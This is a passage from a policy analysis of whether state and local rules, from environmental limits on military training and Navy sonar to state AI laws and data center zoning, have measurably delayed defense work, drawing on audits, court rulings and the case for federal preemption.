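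A Florida university with a Pentagon contract to study how a virus might become more dangerous could therefore fall under the ban. If the university challenged the ban, a court might follow the reasoning that let Cambridge stop the nerve agent tests. An Army laboratory run by federal employees would have a much stronger claim to exemption.

Florida's ban does not affect research funded or conducted before May 11, 2023, so existing projects could continue. Its effects would appear later, when scientists dropped proposals or took them to other states. To measure those effects, researchers could compare how many applications for federal money to study dangerous pathogens came from scientists in Florida and in similar states before and after that date, counting defense grants separately. Even a sharp fall in Florida would not prove that defense research was delayed, because a laboratory in another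 state might have finished the same project on schedule.

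## Audits and activity counts: training ranges, sonar and rocket launches

Any loss from Florida's ban would mostly be proposals that scientists never wrote. Military training is better documented, because the armed forces schedule exercises in advance and regularly rate whether their units are ready for war. GAO used those records in 2002, 2003 and 2008 to look for harm from environmental laws and other outside pressures. It found canceled and altered exercises, but hardly any units that blamed these limits for their lack of readiness.

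### Two early reviews

The Pentagon calls these outside pressures "encroachment". GAO's *Military Training* (2002) lists eight kinds: endangered species, protected marine life, air pollution, noise, leftover munitions, urban growth, and competition for airspace and for radio frequencies. Only some involve regulation. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, for example, signals from nearby commercial operators interfered with the base's target control system.

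Most of the laws at issue were federal. States had influence mainly through the air pollution and hazardous waste laws they help administer. A base in an area with poor air quality had to work with state or local regulators to offset new emissions. Air-quality rules limited the Army's use of smoke generators at Fort Lewis, Washington, and the base voluntarily stopped some demolition training after neighbors complained about noise.

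The auditors visited four installations and two major commands, and each had lost some ability to train. They checked the monthly readiness reports of active-duty units for fiscal year 2001. A unit below the highest rating had to choose its reasons from a list that included inadequate training areas. Few units reported low training readiness, and those that did rarely cited inadequate training areas. The Pentagon mentioned encroachment only twice in its quarterly readiness reports to Congress between April 1999 and December 2001.

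The costs were just as hard to find. Officials described extra travel and the hiring of marine biologists, but nobody had totaled the costs. Military spending on conservation, which includes managing endangered species, rose from $105 million in fiscal 1996 to $136 million in 1998 and fell to $124 million in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. Those figures don't show costs rising out of control, but they leave out the cost of many workarounds, which the services paid for from general operating funds.

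In April 2003 a GAO director, Barry Holman, told a Senate committee not to treat the lack of reported harm as "no data, no problem!" In the written testimony, *Military Training* (Holman, 2003), Holman blamed the Pentagon for not fully assessing the problem. By then the Air Force had rated its flight training C-2, meaning that deficiencies had a limited impact, and attributed this partly to encroachment. The Special Operations Command, by contrast, reported that none of the eight encroachment pressures had yet stopped its training, mostly because its commanders and sergeants were good at finding workarounds. Those workarounds took money and staff, and sending units to distant ranges used up some of their limited days away from home.

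### Seventeen sites in 2008

The most thorough review was GAO's *Military Training* (2008), which the House Armed Services Committee requested. Auditors visited 17 training sites and examined readiness data for active-duty combat units in fiscal years 2006 and 2007. They also read commanders' written comments for the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. For the Air Force, they relied on what officials told them and did not review the data themselves.

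GAO chose the sites because its earlier work had found encroachment problems at some of them, and the Pentagon agreed that the problems continued. The results therefore cannot be generalized to all military training, but choosing these sites should have made serious harm easier to find.

The clearest count came from the Barry M. Goldwater Range in Arizona, where training officials said that endangered Sonoran pronghorn in the target area led to the cancellation of 72 of 878 F-16 exercises in 2004, or about 8 percent. It is not clear how many of those exercises pilots completed later. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, new bald eagle nests forced naval special-warfare teams to cancel training eight times in just over three years. The teams trained later or at less suitable sites.

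Some lost training was harder to make up. On San Clemente Island, off California, the Navy could not fire illumination rounds during the fire season, which generally lasted eight months. Navy officials said some sailors therefore did not get that training until after they deployed. At Camp Pendleton, on the California coast, Marines could use only about 6 percent of 17 miles of beach for major amphibious landings, although competing land uses were also responsible.

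Units usually found a workaround, though. Marines at Camp Pendleton planted flags to represent foxholes instead of digging them. At several bases, trainers told soldiers and Marines to treat closed areas as minefields or holy sites.

Pentagon officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Some told GAO that repeated departures from realistic training could leave units vulnerable in combat, even if they had met every formal requirement. They also said restrictions were gradually accumulating and would increasingly threaten readiness. Others pointed out that troops overseas must avoid mosques, churches and minefields, so planning around closed areas was realistic in some respects. Two years of readiness data could not rule out a slow decline. To test for one, auditors would have to count the same kinds of training at the same ranges over many years.

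The data did not confirm that environmental laws had harmed readiness overall. Commanders of undertrained units gave other reasons, such as shortages of people or equipment. But the reporting system did not systematically record whether a range could support the training a unit needed. Commanders did not have to mention environmental restrictions, and officials said many left them out because the unit had completed the task with a workaround. A unit could therefore receive the same rating whether it dug foxholes or planted flags in their place.

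The readiness data are therefore weak evidence that the restrictions did no harm, but better evidence against a very large effect. If restrictions had kept many units from completing their required training, ratings should have fallen, and at least some commanders would probably have explained why.

The Army was testing a system that scored encroachment directly, but officials at several installations thought its reports exaggerated the restrictions. GAO compared the system's data with the land actually available for training at Fort Lewis and at Fort Stewart, Georgia, and found discrepancies.

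### The request for more exemptions

GAO also examined the three exemptions that Congress had refused to grant the Pentagon, which covered parts of the Clean Air Act and two waste and cleanup laws. States help enforce these laws, so this part of the review is the most relevant to state regulation. GAO concluded that the Pentagon had not made "a sound business case" for any of the three.

The Pentagon could not name a case in which the Clean Air Act had prevented it from moving troops or equipment. When it asked the services before the 2005 round of base closures, they said that moving activities into areas with poor air quality would not be a problem. It also could not name a private lawsuit under the hazardous waste law that had affected training on an active range. The Army had restricted firing at one Alaskan range, but on its own initiative, after a study linked white phosphorus munitions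 to waterfowl deaths.

The Pentagon had some basis for fearing the loss of a range. In 1997 the federal government, rather than a state or local one, essentially ended live-fire training at the Massachusetts Military Reservation under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, after chemicals from munitions leached into drinking water. But by 2002 no other training installation in the continental United States had been affected in the same way.

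In its formal reply, the Pentagon agreed that future requests should include an analysis of costs, benefits and risks, but maintained that it had already explained the risks "to the extent feasible". The administration left all three exemptions out of its next defense bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. The military had seldom used the case-by-case exemptions already in the law, but officials had approved every request.

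### Navy sonar and California's coast

Coastal consistency review is based on a coastal program that the state writes and the Commerce Secretary approves. A federal agency whose plans would affect the coast must follow that program as far as practicable. The agency tells the state how it will do so, and the state agrees or objects. The agency can proceed over an objection unless a court stops it. If a court rules against the agency, the President may exempt the activity, but only if the Commerce Secretary certifies that mediation is unlikely to work.

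The Navy went through all these steps in a dispute over sonar, which Alexander recounts in *Whales and Sonar* (2008). Mid-frequency active sonar sends pulses of sound through the water and picks up the echoes. The Navy considers it the only reliable way to track quiet diesel-electric submarines, and a group of warships must show that it can find these submarines before it can deploy. But the sound may injure whales or disrupt their behavior.

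In February 2007 the Navy concluded that 14 exercises planned off southern California through January 2009 would not significantly affect the environment. It told California that the exercises would not affect coastal resources and declined to adopt the protections the state wanted. Environmental groups led by the Natural Resources Defense Council sued under both the coastal law and the National Environmental Policy Act.

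On August 7 a federal judge found that the groups would probably win on both claims and prohibited sonar in the 11 remaining exercises. An appeals court suspended the order on August 31, then reinstated it on November 13 and told the judge to narrow it. By Alexander's timeline, the complete ban was in force for about 75 days in all. The Navy had planned an exercise about every seven weeks on average, so the ban could have disrupted one or two exercises.

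In January 2008 the judge let the exercises proceed under six restrictions. The Navy objected most to two of them:

- Ships had to turn off their sonar when anyone spotted a marine mammal within 2,200 yards. The Navy's own limit was 200 yards, so the shutdown area grew by a factor of (2,200 ÷ 200)², or 121.
- Ships had to reduce their sonar by 6 decibels, to about a quarter of its power, during "surface ducting". In these conditions sonar works better near the surface but worse at depth, where a submarine can hide.

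In mid-January, President George W. Bush exempted the exercises from the coastal law. The White House's environmental council also excused the Navy from environmental review, citing an emergency. The judge rejected the council's decision because the exercises were routine and the Navy had planned them long before. In 1991, by contrast, another court had accepted an emergency exception for night flights from an Air Force base during the Gulf crisis. The judge's ruling left the sonar restrictions in place, although the appeals court softened the two disputed ones in February.

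The Supreme Court lifted those two restrictions that November in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The Navy had not challenged the other four. The majority held that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the possible harm to marine mammals, and that the lower courts should have deferred to senior officers' specific predictions. A training scenario could take days to develop, and a single extra shutdown could waste that work. The majority did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

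The appeals court had called the harm to training "speculative", partly because ships had voluntarily turned off their sonar when they saw animals more than 200 yards away. The Supreme Court replied that the ships had done so only when it made no tactical difference. It also held that the Navy did not have to wait until it could no longer train enough forces before asking for relief. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to lift an injunction, but it doesn't measure the actual loss, since the officers' statements were predictions, like the Navy's forecasts in Idaho.

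The Navy told Congress that it had completed 12 major exercises with this kind of sonar in 2007, according to GAO's 2008 review. The count shows that training continued in the year of the first ban, but not whether the California exercises ran on time. Better evidence would be the dates when each group of warships was due to be certified and the dates when it was certified. GAO reported one definite stoppage, in 2006, when an injunction kept the Navy from using sonar for three days during a multinational exercise near Hawaii.

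California probably contributed little to any delay. The judge had found likely violations of both the federal review law and the coastal law, and the restrictions continued for about ten months after the President set the coastal law aside. Preempting California's coastal program would therefore not have freed the Navy from the restrictions. The state's objections may have encouraged the lawsuit, but the environmental groups had a separate federal claim.

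The California Coastal Commission, which reviews federal activities for the state, objected to Navy sonar training again in 2018. Among other things, it asked ships to turn off their sonar when a marine mammal or sea turtle came within two kilometers, though it could not require them to. That distance is almost exactly the 2,200 yards that the Supreme Court had rejected ten years earlier, which shows that a state can lose in court and still ask for the same protection.

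### Rocket launches from Vandenberg

The commission's limited power was clearer in a dispute over SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which launches Falcon 9 rockets from Vandenberg Space Force Base, on the coast northwest of Los Angeles. In October 2024 the military asked the commission to agree to an increase from 36 to 50 SpaceX launches a year at the base. The commission voted 6–4 against it, according to SpaceX's account in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Claims Political Bias Against Musk on California Launches* (2024).

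The commission and the military disagreed about whether the launches were a federal activity. If they were, the military could go ahead over the commission's objection, but if they were SpaceX's private business, the company would need a state coastal development permit, which California could refuse. Noozhawk's *SpaceX gets settlement apology in lawsuit against Coastal Commission* describes the permit process as more rigorous and expensive. The classification therefore mattered much more than the number of launches in the October request.

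The Air Force disregarded the objection and went ahead with the larger schedule, according to the Washington Examiner's *California agency apologizes to SpaceX over political bias in settlement*. SpaceX sued the commission five days after the vote. KEYT's *SpaceX files federal lawsuit against California Coastal Commission’s decision* (2024) reports that the company argued the state had no jurisdiction over federal activities at the base. SpaceX also accused the commission of political discrimination, because some commissioners had criticized Musk's politics during the hearing.

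SpaceX launched more than 60 Falcon rockets from Vandenberg in 2025, according to Noozhawk. That was well above the old limit of 36 and above the 50 the commission had opposed. On October 10, 2025, the Air Force approved up to 100 launches a year despite a 9–0 vote against the plan, according to *SpaceX to Continue Blasting Our Central Coast* (Cantu, 2026), an update to a petition against the launches. By late April 2026, SpaceX had made more than two dozen launches that year, a pace of about 75 for the full year.

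The lawsuit ended that month. The commission apologized for the political comments and agreed never to require a coastal development permit for Falcon launches at two of the base's launch complexes. It did not admit unlawful conduct, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, Musk Get Bias Apology From California Coastal Agency* (2026). SpaceX agreed to share data on sonic booms at the Channel Islands. The commission still claims authority over some effects outside the base, such as the closure of a county beach during launches, and SpaceX may contest that claim.

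Given these numbers, the commission's objection probably didn't hold down the total number of launches. SpaceX might have launched even more without the dispute, but it was using only one launch complex at Vandenberg for the Falcon 9, which may have limited launches more than anything the state did. The company planned to convert a second complex.

A yearly total also mixes military and commercial flights. If the commission had delayed one urgent military satellite, a busy year of commercial launches would hide the delay. In *SpaceX Vs. California*, Kerry Jackson of the Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, argues that commercial launches matter to defense too, because the military depends on commercial communications. Jackson quotes a retired Air Force general in support. If Jackson is right, the total is a more useful measure, but it still does not show whether any particular satellite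 reached orbit late.

### Readiness, permission and output

Readiness ratings, limits on permitted activity and counts of completed work can suggest different effects for the same rule. Suppose a squadron wants to fly 100 practice missions, an environmental rule allows 90, and bad weather would limit it to 85 even without the rule. The rule then prevents no missions, although its limit is 10 below what the squadron wanted and the flight log shows a shortfall of 15. If 85 missions are enough for the squadron's readiness rating, the rating does not change.

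Permission is the easiest of the three to measure and the most likely to exaggerate harm. Vandenberg's old limit of 36 launches, for example, would be a poor guide to SpaceX's activity in 2025, when the company launched far more. Readiness ratings are more likely to miss harm, because a unit can meet its requirements with inferior training. Counts of flights or launches show whether work continued, but not whether it was as useful or whether it would have increased faster without the rule.

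A Marine Corps study that GAO described in 2002 came closer to measuring the quality of training. It divided the training of two types of units and two military specialties at Camp Pendleton into tasks, then assessed which tasks Marines could perform there to the required standard. They could perform 60 to 69 percent of the tasks in one continuous operation, such as a landing followed by an advance inland, and 75 to 92 percent when they could do the tasks separately at different places on the base. A readiness rating probably would not have shown that difference.

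Even this study could not attribute the whole gap to regulation, because terrain and recreational areas also limited training at the base. Many other bases were too small. The Army found that only 22 percent of its active-duty U.S. installations had enough land for their light maneuver training, and 42 percent had enough for heavy maneuvers. To isolate the effect of a state rule, a study would have to record which tasks a unit could have performed at the same base without the rule, and whether the unit performed them elsewhere before deploying.

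## State AI laws and data center limits: what they require and what delay has been measured

Three of the four state AI laws that matter most to developers were not in force in early December 2026, so nobody could yet run a study of them like the Marine Corps' at Camp Pendleton. The fourth, California's law on advanced AI models, had been in force for eleven months. Similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect in January 2027. Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the Justice Department had called a threat to national security, never took effect, and the legislature has replaced it with a narrower one.

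### California, New York and Illinois

These three states regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A safety framework is a company's written plan for keeping its models from causing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or a large-scale hack.

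Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists its four main duties:

- Publish a safety framework on the company's website.
- Post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties.
- Send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.
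- Report critical safety incidents.

In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected SB 53 to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers when it took effect on January 1, 2026. BillTrack50's summary of the bill (2025) lists penalties of up to $1 million and mentions safeguards for trade secrets and national security.

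None of the four duties requires a company to wait for the state's permission. Boston University needed the city's approval before it could start its most dangerous research, but a frontier developer can release a model as soon as it has posted its report. The report can still delay the release if it takes longer than the company's other preparations. For example, if a company plans to test a model through the end of April and its staff write the report during that time, the report adds no delay. If they finish it on May 10, the release is ten days late. The company's records of when it finished testing and the report would show whether the report caused a delay.

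The reporting duty could also cover defense work. It applies when a company makes a model available to third parties, and a military customer might count as one. If so, the company would have to publish something about the model before the armed forces could use it. The national security safeguards should limit what the company must reveal, but the Pentagon might not want the public to know the model exists.

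New York's RAISE Act applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

According to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), a review of state AI laws for the Institute for Family Studies, New York also has a stronger provision, which prohibits a company from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Such a ban could keep a finished model off the market for months. But AEI's later comparison describes transparency as central to all three laws, so Hayden may have been describing an earlier version of New York's law.

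Illinois's law, SB 315, borrows from both states and adds a requirement that an independent auditor review whether a developer is following its own safety policies. The bill passed with nearly unanimous support from both parties, ABC News reported. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the annual audits begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit mostly checks what a company has already done, so it is unlikely to delay a particular model, though it could take time from the staff who prepare releases.

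The three laws overlap a good deal, and where California and New York differ, a company can comply with both by following the stricter rule. For example, reporting every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. The decryption bills of 2016 posed a harder problem because a phone built to satisfy one state would have been less secure everywhere, while a longer report for New York does not make a model worse in California.

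### What Colorado's first law exempted

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 17, 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination, according to a summary in Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Businesses that used the systems ("deployers") had to assess the systems' effects and tell the state attorney general within 90 days if they discovered discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and a violation counted as an unfair trade practice.

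Colorado's AI law broadly exempted defense work (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It did not apply to work under a contract with the Defense Department, the Commerce Department or NASA, or to AI that any federal agency acquired. Neither exemption covered systems that helped decide who got a job or a home. The law also allowed companies to research and test a system before putting it on the market, as long as they did not test it under real-world conditions.

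So a contractor building software to identify missile launches for the Pentagon would have had no duties under the law. If the same contractor used AI to screen job applicants in Colorado, it would have had to follow the law's hiring rules. The contractor bore the burden of proving that it qualified for an exemption, which might have required some legal work, but the law would have had almost no direct effect on weapons or intelligence programs.

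An indirect effect was more plausible. The Justice Department's national security argument was that the law promoted "ideological bias", according to the law firm Jenner & Block. If a developer had changed a general-purpose model to comply with Colorado's law and then sold the same model to the Pentagon, any resulting loss of quality would have affected the Pentagon too. Showing such a loss would require comparing a model before and after the change on tasks that matter to the military. The law never took effect, so no company had to make such a change.

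### The lawsuit and the repeal

The law was originally due to take effect on February 1, 2026. State leaders were uneasy about it from the start. In May 2025 Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other Colorado officials asked the legislature to postpone it until January 2027, according to a complaint filed by xAI (2026). The legislature postponed it only to June 30, 2026, in a special session that year.

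xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law violated the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the guarantees of due process and equal protection. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time it had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Colorado's was also the only state AI law that President Trump had named in his December 2025 executive order.

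In the Oakland case, the Justice Department relied on the federal government's power over defense. In Colorado, it argued that the law discriminated by race because it pushed companies to adjust their systems for demographic balance and exempted efforts to increase diversity. The department also had a right to join the case because of this argument. The judge admitted it under a provision of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers equal protection cases of general public importance, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

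Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked for a pause, noting that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. The order prohibits Weiser from even opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It protects every company, not just xAI, and covers any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

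Colorado legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Governor Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed that the 2024 act would therefore never take effect.

Polis and the technology industry had been asking for changes to the law since 2024. In March 2026, before xAI sued, Polis published a proposal that dropped the law's requirements for bias audits and detailed plans to reduce discrimination. The lawsuit may have added urgency to the repeal, but it did not start the effort to change the law. It clearly produced the pause, although the repeal soon made the pause unnecessary for the old law. No court has ruled on whether either Colorado law is constitutional.

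The case may not go much further. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supports state AI laws, noted that the replacement law removes many of the provisions xAI challenged, which could make some or all of the company's claims moot. EPIC also noted that Weiser had joined 39 other attorneys general in opposing a federal moratorium on such laws, so his willingness to pause this one did not mean he wanted the federal government to take over AI regulation.

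By mid-November the docket showed no request from xAI for a preliminary injunction. The company does not have to file one until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for the new law. Weiser's office proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). The new law sets a January 1, 2027, deadline for the main rules and takes effect the same day.

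These dates could give companies extra time. If Weiser adopted the rules on January 1, xAI would have until January 29 to file. If xAI filed that day and the judge ruled the same day, the state still could not act on anything a company did through February 12, and a ruling would probably take longer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) therefore says the law takes effect on January 1 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

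### What the replacement requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on notices and records. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, home, loan, insurance, health care or government benefits. Developers must tell their business customers what the system is for, what kinds of data they used to train it, and when not to use it. A business must notify people before using the system on them. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the system's role, and the person can correct wrong data and request human review.

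Most of the law's requirements do not apply to a general-purpose chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits them. They also do not apply to cybersecurity tools or to systems that a company uses only for research.

Unlike the 2024 act, the new law has no exemption for defense contracts. A contractor that sells the Pentagon a system for deciding which military families in Colorado qualify for a benefit would have been exempt under the old law, but might now have to supply the required documents. A court might still excuse the contractor if the state's demand amounted to regulating the Pentagon itself. The missing exemption makes no difference for most military technology, such as radars and drones, because it doesn't make decisions about Coloradans' benefits or mortgages.

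Enforcement will probably be light at first. The attorney general generally must give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation before suing. This protection expires in 2030 and does not cover companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the new law, assuming the work would take two fifths of one employee's time.

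That figure is the state's cost, and companies together will spend much more. A good estimate of their costs would count only the work the law added, since a business that sells hiring software already writes instructions and keeps version records. Readers would also need to know who paid for it. The law requires the attorney general to report in January 2028 and January 2029 how many cases the office has filed and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time, which will provide some evidence on enforcement.

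The table compares the frontier laws with Colorado's two laws.

| Law | Who must comply | Start date | How it could hold up a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 1, 2026 | The company must post a report before releasing a new model |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | January 1, 2027 | By Hayden's account, a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable risks |
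| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Audits could take up staff time |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Developers and users of high-risk AI systems | Repealed before it took effect | It never applied |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users of AI that influences important decisions about people | January 1, 2027 | A business must notify people before using the system on them |

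### A state law that an AI company failed to stop

A 2026 Minnesota law is a small test of how much harm a company can show when a state AI law does take effect. It banned AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 for each violation. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law was to take effect, arguing that the ban restricted free speech.

The judge twice refused to block the law. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the court denied an emergency order on July 31 because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. On September 4 the judge also denied a preliminary injunction, finding no irreparable harm and concluding that the balance of interests tipped "steeply" toward the state. xAI appealed the same day.

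This ruling has nothing to do with defense, and it does not prove that the law did xAI no harm. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. But a company that expected a state law to damage its business badly would normally have sued sooner. Arthur D. Little, for example, went to court three days after Cambridge banned its nerve agent tests.

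### Counting laws instead of bills

The number of laws enacted is a better starting point for assessing state AI regulation than the number of bills, because failed bills have no legal force. Critics of state regulation often cite the bill count, however. The White House adviser David Sacks, for example, has spoken of 1,200 AI bills in a single year.

State legislators introduced 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted 136, according to figures from the legislative tracker MultiState that Hayden cites. Only 26 of the new laws, or about 2 percent of the bills introduced, directly regulated AI companies. Hayden also reviewed 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 through 2025 and found that 33, from 12 states, contained rules specifically for developers or deployers.

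Many of the other laws have little to do with what a company may build. Eighty-two of them, in 38 states, deal with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Another 43 are budget laws, some of which help the industry. North Carolina, for instance, gave its state university $3.5 million for AI research. North Dakota and Utah passed laws stating that an AI system is not legally a person.

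The figure of 33 depends heavily on which laws are counted. The same review lists 69 laws in 28 states under consumer protection. Some of those restrict government agencies instead of companies, and others ban certain uses of AI without imposing special duties on its developers. A lawyer advising a hospital or an insurer might reasonably count more than 33.

The count also includes laws that companies never had to obey, such as Colorado's 2024 act. Hayden notes that an enacted law is not necessarily in effect. Because the review ends in 2025, the count leaves out the Colorado act's replacement and the new laws in Illinois and Minnesota. ABC News reported in June that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before.

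Even a perfect count of laws would be a poor measure of delay, because a single California law can affect every large frontier developer that does business there, while forty budget laws cannot slow one. A more useful method would be to list the laws that require a company to do something before it releases a model, and then check the release dates. By that standard, SB 53 is the law to study first, because developers have had to comply with it since January 2026.

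### Limits on data centers

Local limits on data centers could slow AI more directly than any of these laws. A company can write a safety report in a few weeks, but a county can block construction of the data center it needs to train a model. Large data centers need land, electricity and usually water for cooling, and cities and counties control much of the zoning and some of the water. A county can refuse to rezone a farm, limit noise, or suspend all applications while it writes new rules. These are ordinary uses of the police power and don't depend on a federal AI law.

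A county that rejects a private company's data center is in a much stronger legal position than Utah would have been if it had cut off the NSA's water, even if the company plans to rent some of the computers to the Pentagon. The federal government could avoid local zoning by building on a military base, but it might still have to buy power and water from outside the base.

The delay from a refusal can be much shorter than it looks. Suppose a county suspends data center applications for a year, and a company that wants to build there cannot connect to the electric grid until 18 months after the suspension begins. If the company can finish construction in the six months between the end of the suspension and the grid connection, the suspension does not delay the data center's opening. If construction takes ten months, the suspension delays the opening by four months.

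A company whose project is rejected can also build somewhere else. If it planned to open in one county in June and opens in another in September, it has lost three months, but in the first county the project will be recorded only as a rejection. The total investment in "blocked" projects can therefore greatly exaggerate the loss. If a company needs one $5 billion data center, applies in three counties and withdraws from two, a tally of rejected and withdrawn applications would include $10 billion in blocked projects, even though the company got the data center it needed. A careful tally would follow each project until its owner built it, moved it or gave up, and would record when the grid connection was due.

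Computing is also easier to move than the Navy's spent fuel. If a new data center in Virginia is late, engineers can train the model in Texas or rent computers from another company, as long as someone has spare capacity. If every large data center is full, the delay could hold up a model by months. The effect on defense depends on who was waiting for the computers. The best evidence would be a contract that promised the Pentagon a certain amount of computing by a certain date, and a record of when the company delivered it.

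## The argument from competitiveness, premise by premise

No public record yet shows that a state AI law delayed a defense project. People who want Congress to override these laws argue mostly that the laws could hurt American companies in a race with China. Such a forecast can be right before there is data to confirm it, but it depends on several claims, some much better supported than others.

### The case for overriding state laws

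In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, warning that they risked "undermining America's leadership position". It offered to share data voluntarily and wanted "relief" from the 781 state AI bills it counted, according to *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025), a Bloomberg Government opinion article that supported the request.

That July, *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank, made the same case. It argued that state mandates would put the country behind China, and pointed to more than 240 bills pending in California, New York, Colorado and Illinois alone. In September, R Street senior fellow Adam Thierer gave a House subcommittee a fuller version of the argument. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025) compared a patchwork of state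 rules to "shooting ourselves in the foot" at the start of an AI cold war.

The Trump administration then adopted the argument. Its executive order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, described a "race with adversaries for supremacy" that American companies could win only without cumbersome regulation. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework that treated AI development as inherently interstate and closely tied to national security (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A month later the Justice Department said laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security".

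At its best, the argument runs like this. The armed forces depend on the same general-purpose models that companies sell to civilians. A developer trains each model once for the whole country, so one large state can change what everyone gets, including the Pentagon. AI improves so quickly that even a short delay is expensive, and by the time a court or Congress removes a bad law, China may have caught up. This reasoning has five premises:

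1. State AI rules reach systems that defense relies on.
2. They change what developers build, or when.
3. Federal remedies come too slowly.
4. The lost time matters against China.
5. One federal rule, or none, would cost less.

A state law could be expensive and badly written without harming national security, so evidence of compliance costs alone does not prove the argument.

### Whether the laws reach military systems

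When the Justice Department joined the suit against Colorado, it named mortgage lending, student admissions and job candidate screening as services the law covered. None of these is military, and the law exempted most work under defense contracts. Neither the executive order nor Thierer's testimony names a military system that a state AI law has affected.

The advocates can give a better answer by pointing to general-purpose models. An article in the national security law publication Lawfare pointed out that AI companies do not train a separate model for each state, because each training run costs millions or even billions of dollars. If a state required developers to leave certain material out of their training data, military customers would also get a model trained without it. The developer could train another version for the Pentagon, but that would take time and a great deal of computing.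 New York's failed bill on phone encryption could have affected soldiers in much the same way, by leading manufacturers to redesign their whole product lines.

This reasoning applies only to laws about how companies develop models, and there are few of those. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a count of 107 AI laws that 41 states passed in 2024. Twenty-two states prohibited using AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required campaigns to disclose it. Such laws have no obvious effect on intelligence analysis or missiles. The premise is plausible for a handful of laws on frontier models, but not for most of the thousand bills that advocates cite.

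### Whether they change what companies build

The most serious charge in the executive order is that Colorado's law might force models "to produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. A model that gave wrong answers would harm military users, but no developer had to change a model to comply because the law never took effect.

Advocates also worry about startups. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argued that startups, unlike large companies, cannot afford lawyers to deal with dozens of state laws, so the rules harm national security by keeping new competitors out. The R Street Institute cited a survey that found 57 definitions of "artificial intelligence" or "automated decision system" in state proposals. Even a small company that broke no rule might have to pay someone to work out which definitions covered it.

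The concern about startups is reasonable, since the young biotechnology companies around Cambridge could not wait long for permission either. But it applies poorly to the frontier AI laws, since New York's revenue threshold, for example, excludes nearly every startup. Small companies are more likely to fall under laws on software for hiring, lending or insurance, which have the least to do with defense.

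Most state rules also require companies to disclose information and don't forbid them to build anything. In November 2025, Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote in *AI Federalism* that the state AI laws then in effect did not significantly burden developers or the businesses using their systems. Bullock called the fear of state overregulation legitimate but still speculative. California's frontier law took effect five weeks later. It requires a report before each release but does not specify how the developer must train the model.

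Stricter bills have mostly failed within the states. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of large models liable for some harms. Virginia's governor vetoed a bill resembling Colorado's law, and Texas narrowed its version before passing it. Advocates of preemption can fairly reply that a governor who vetoed a bill could change their mind, or a successor could sign a similar one. Bullock concedes a related point, that an early rule can become entrenched and shape an industry long after anyone would choose it.

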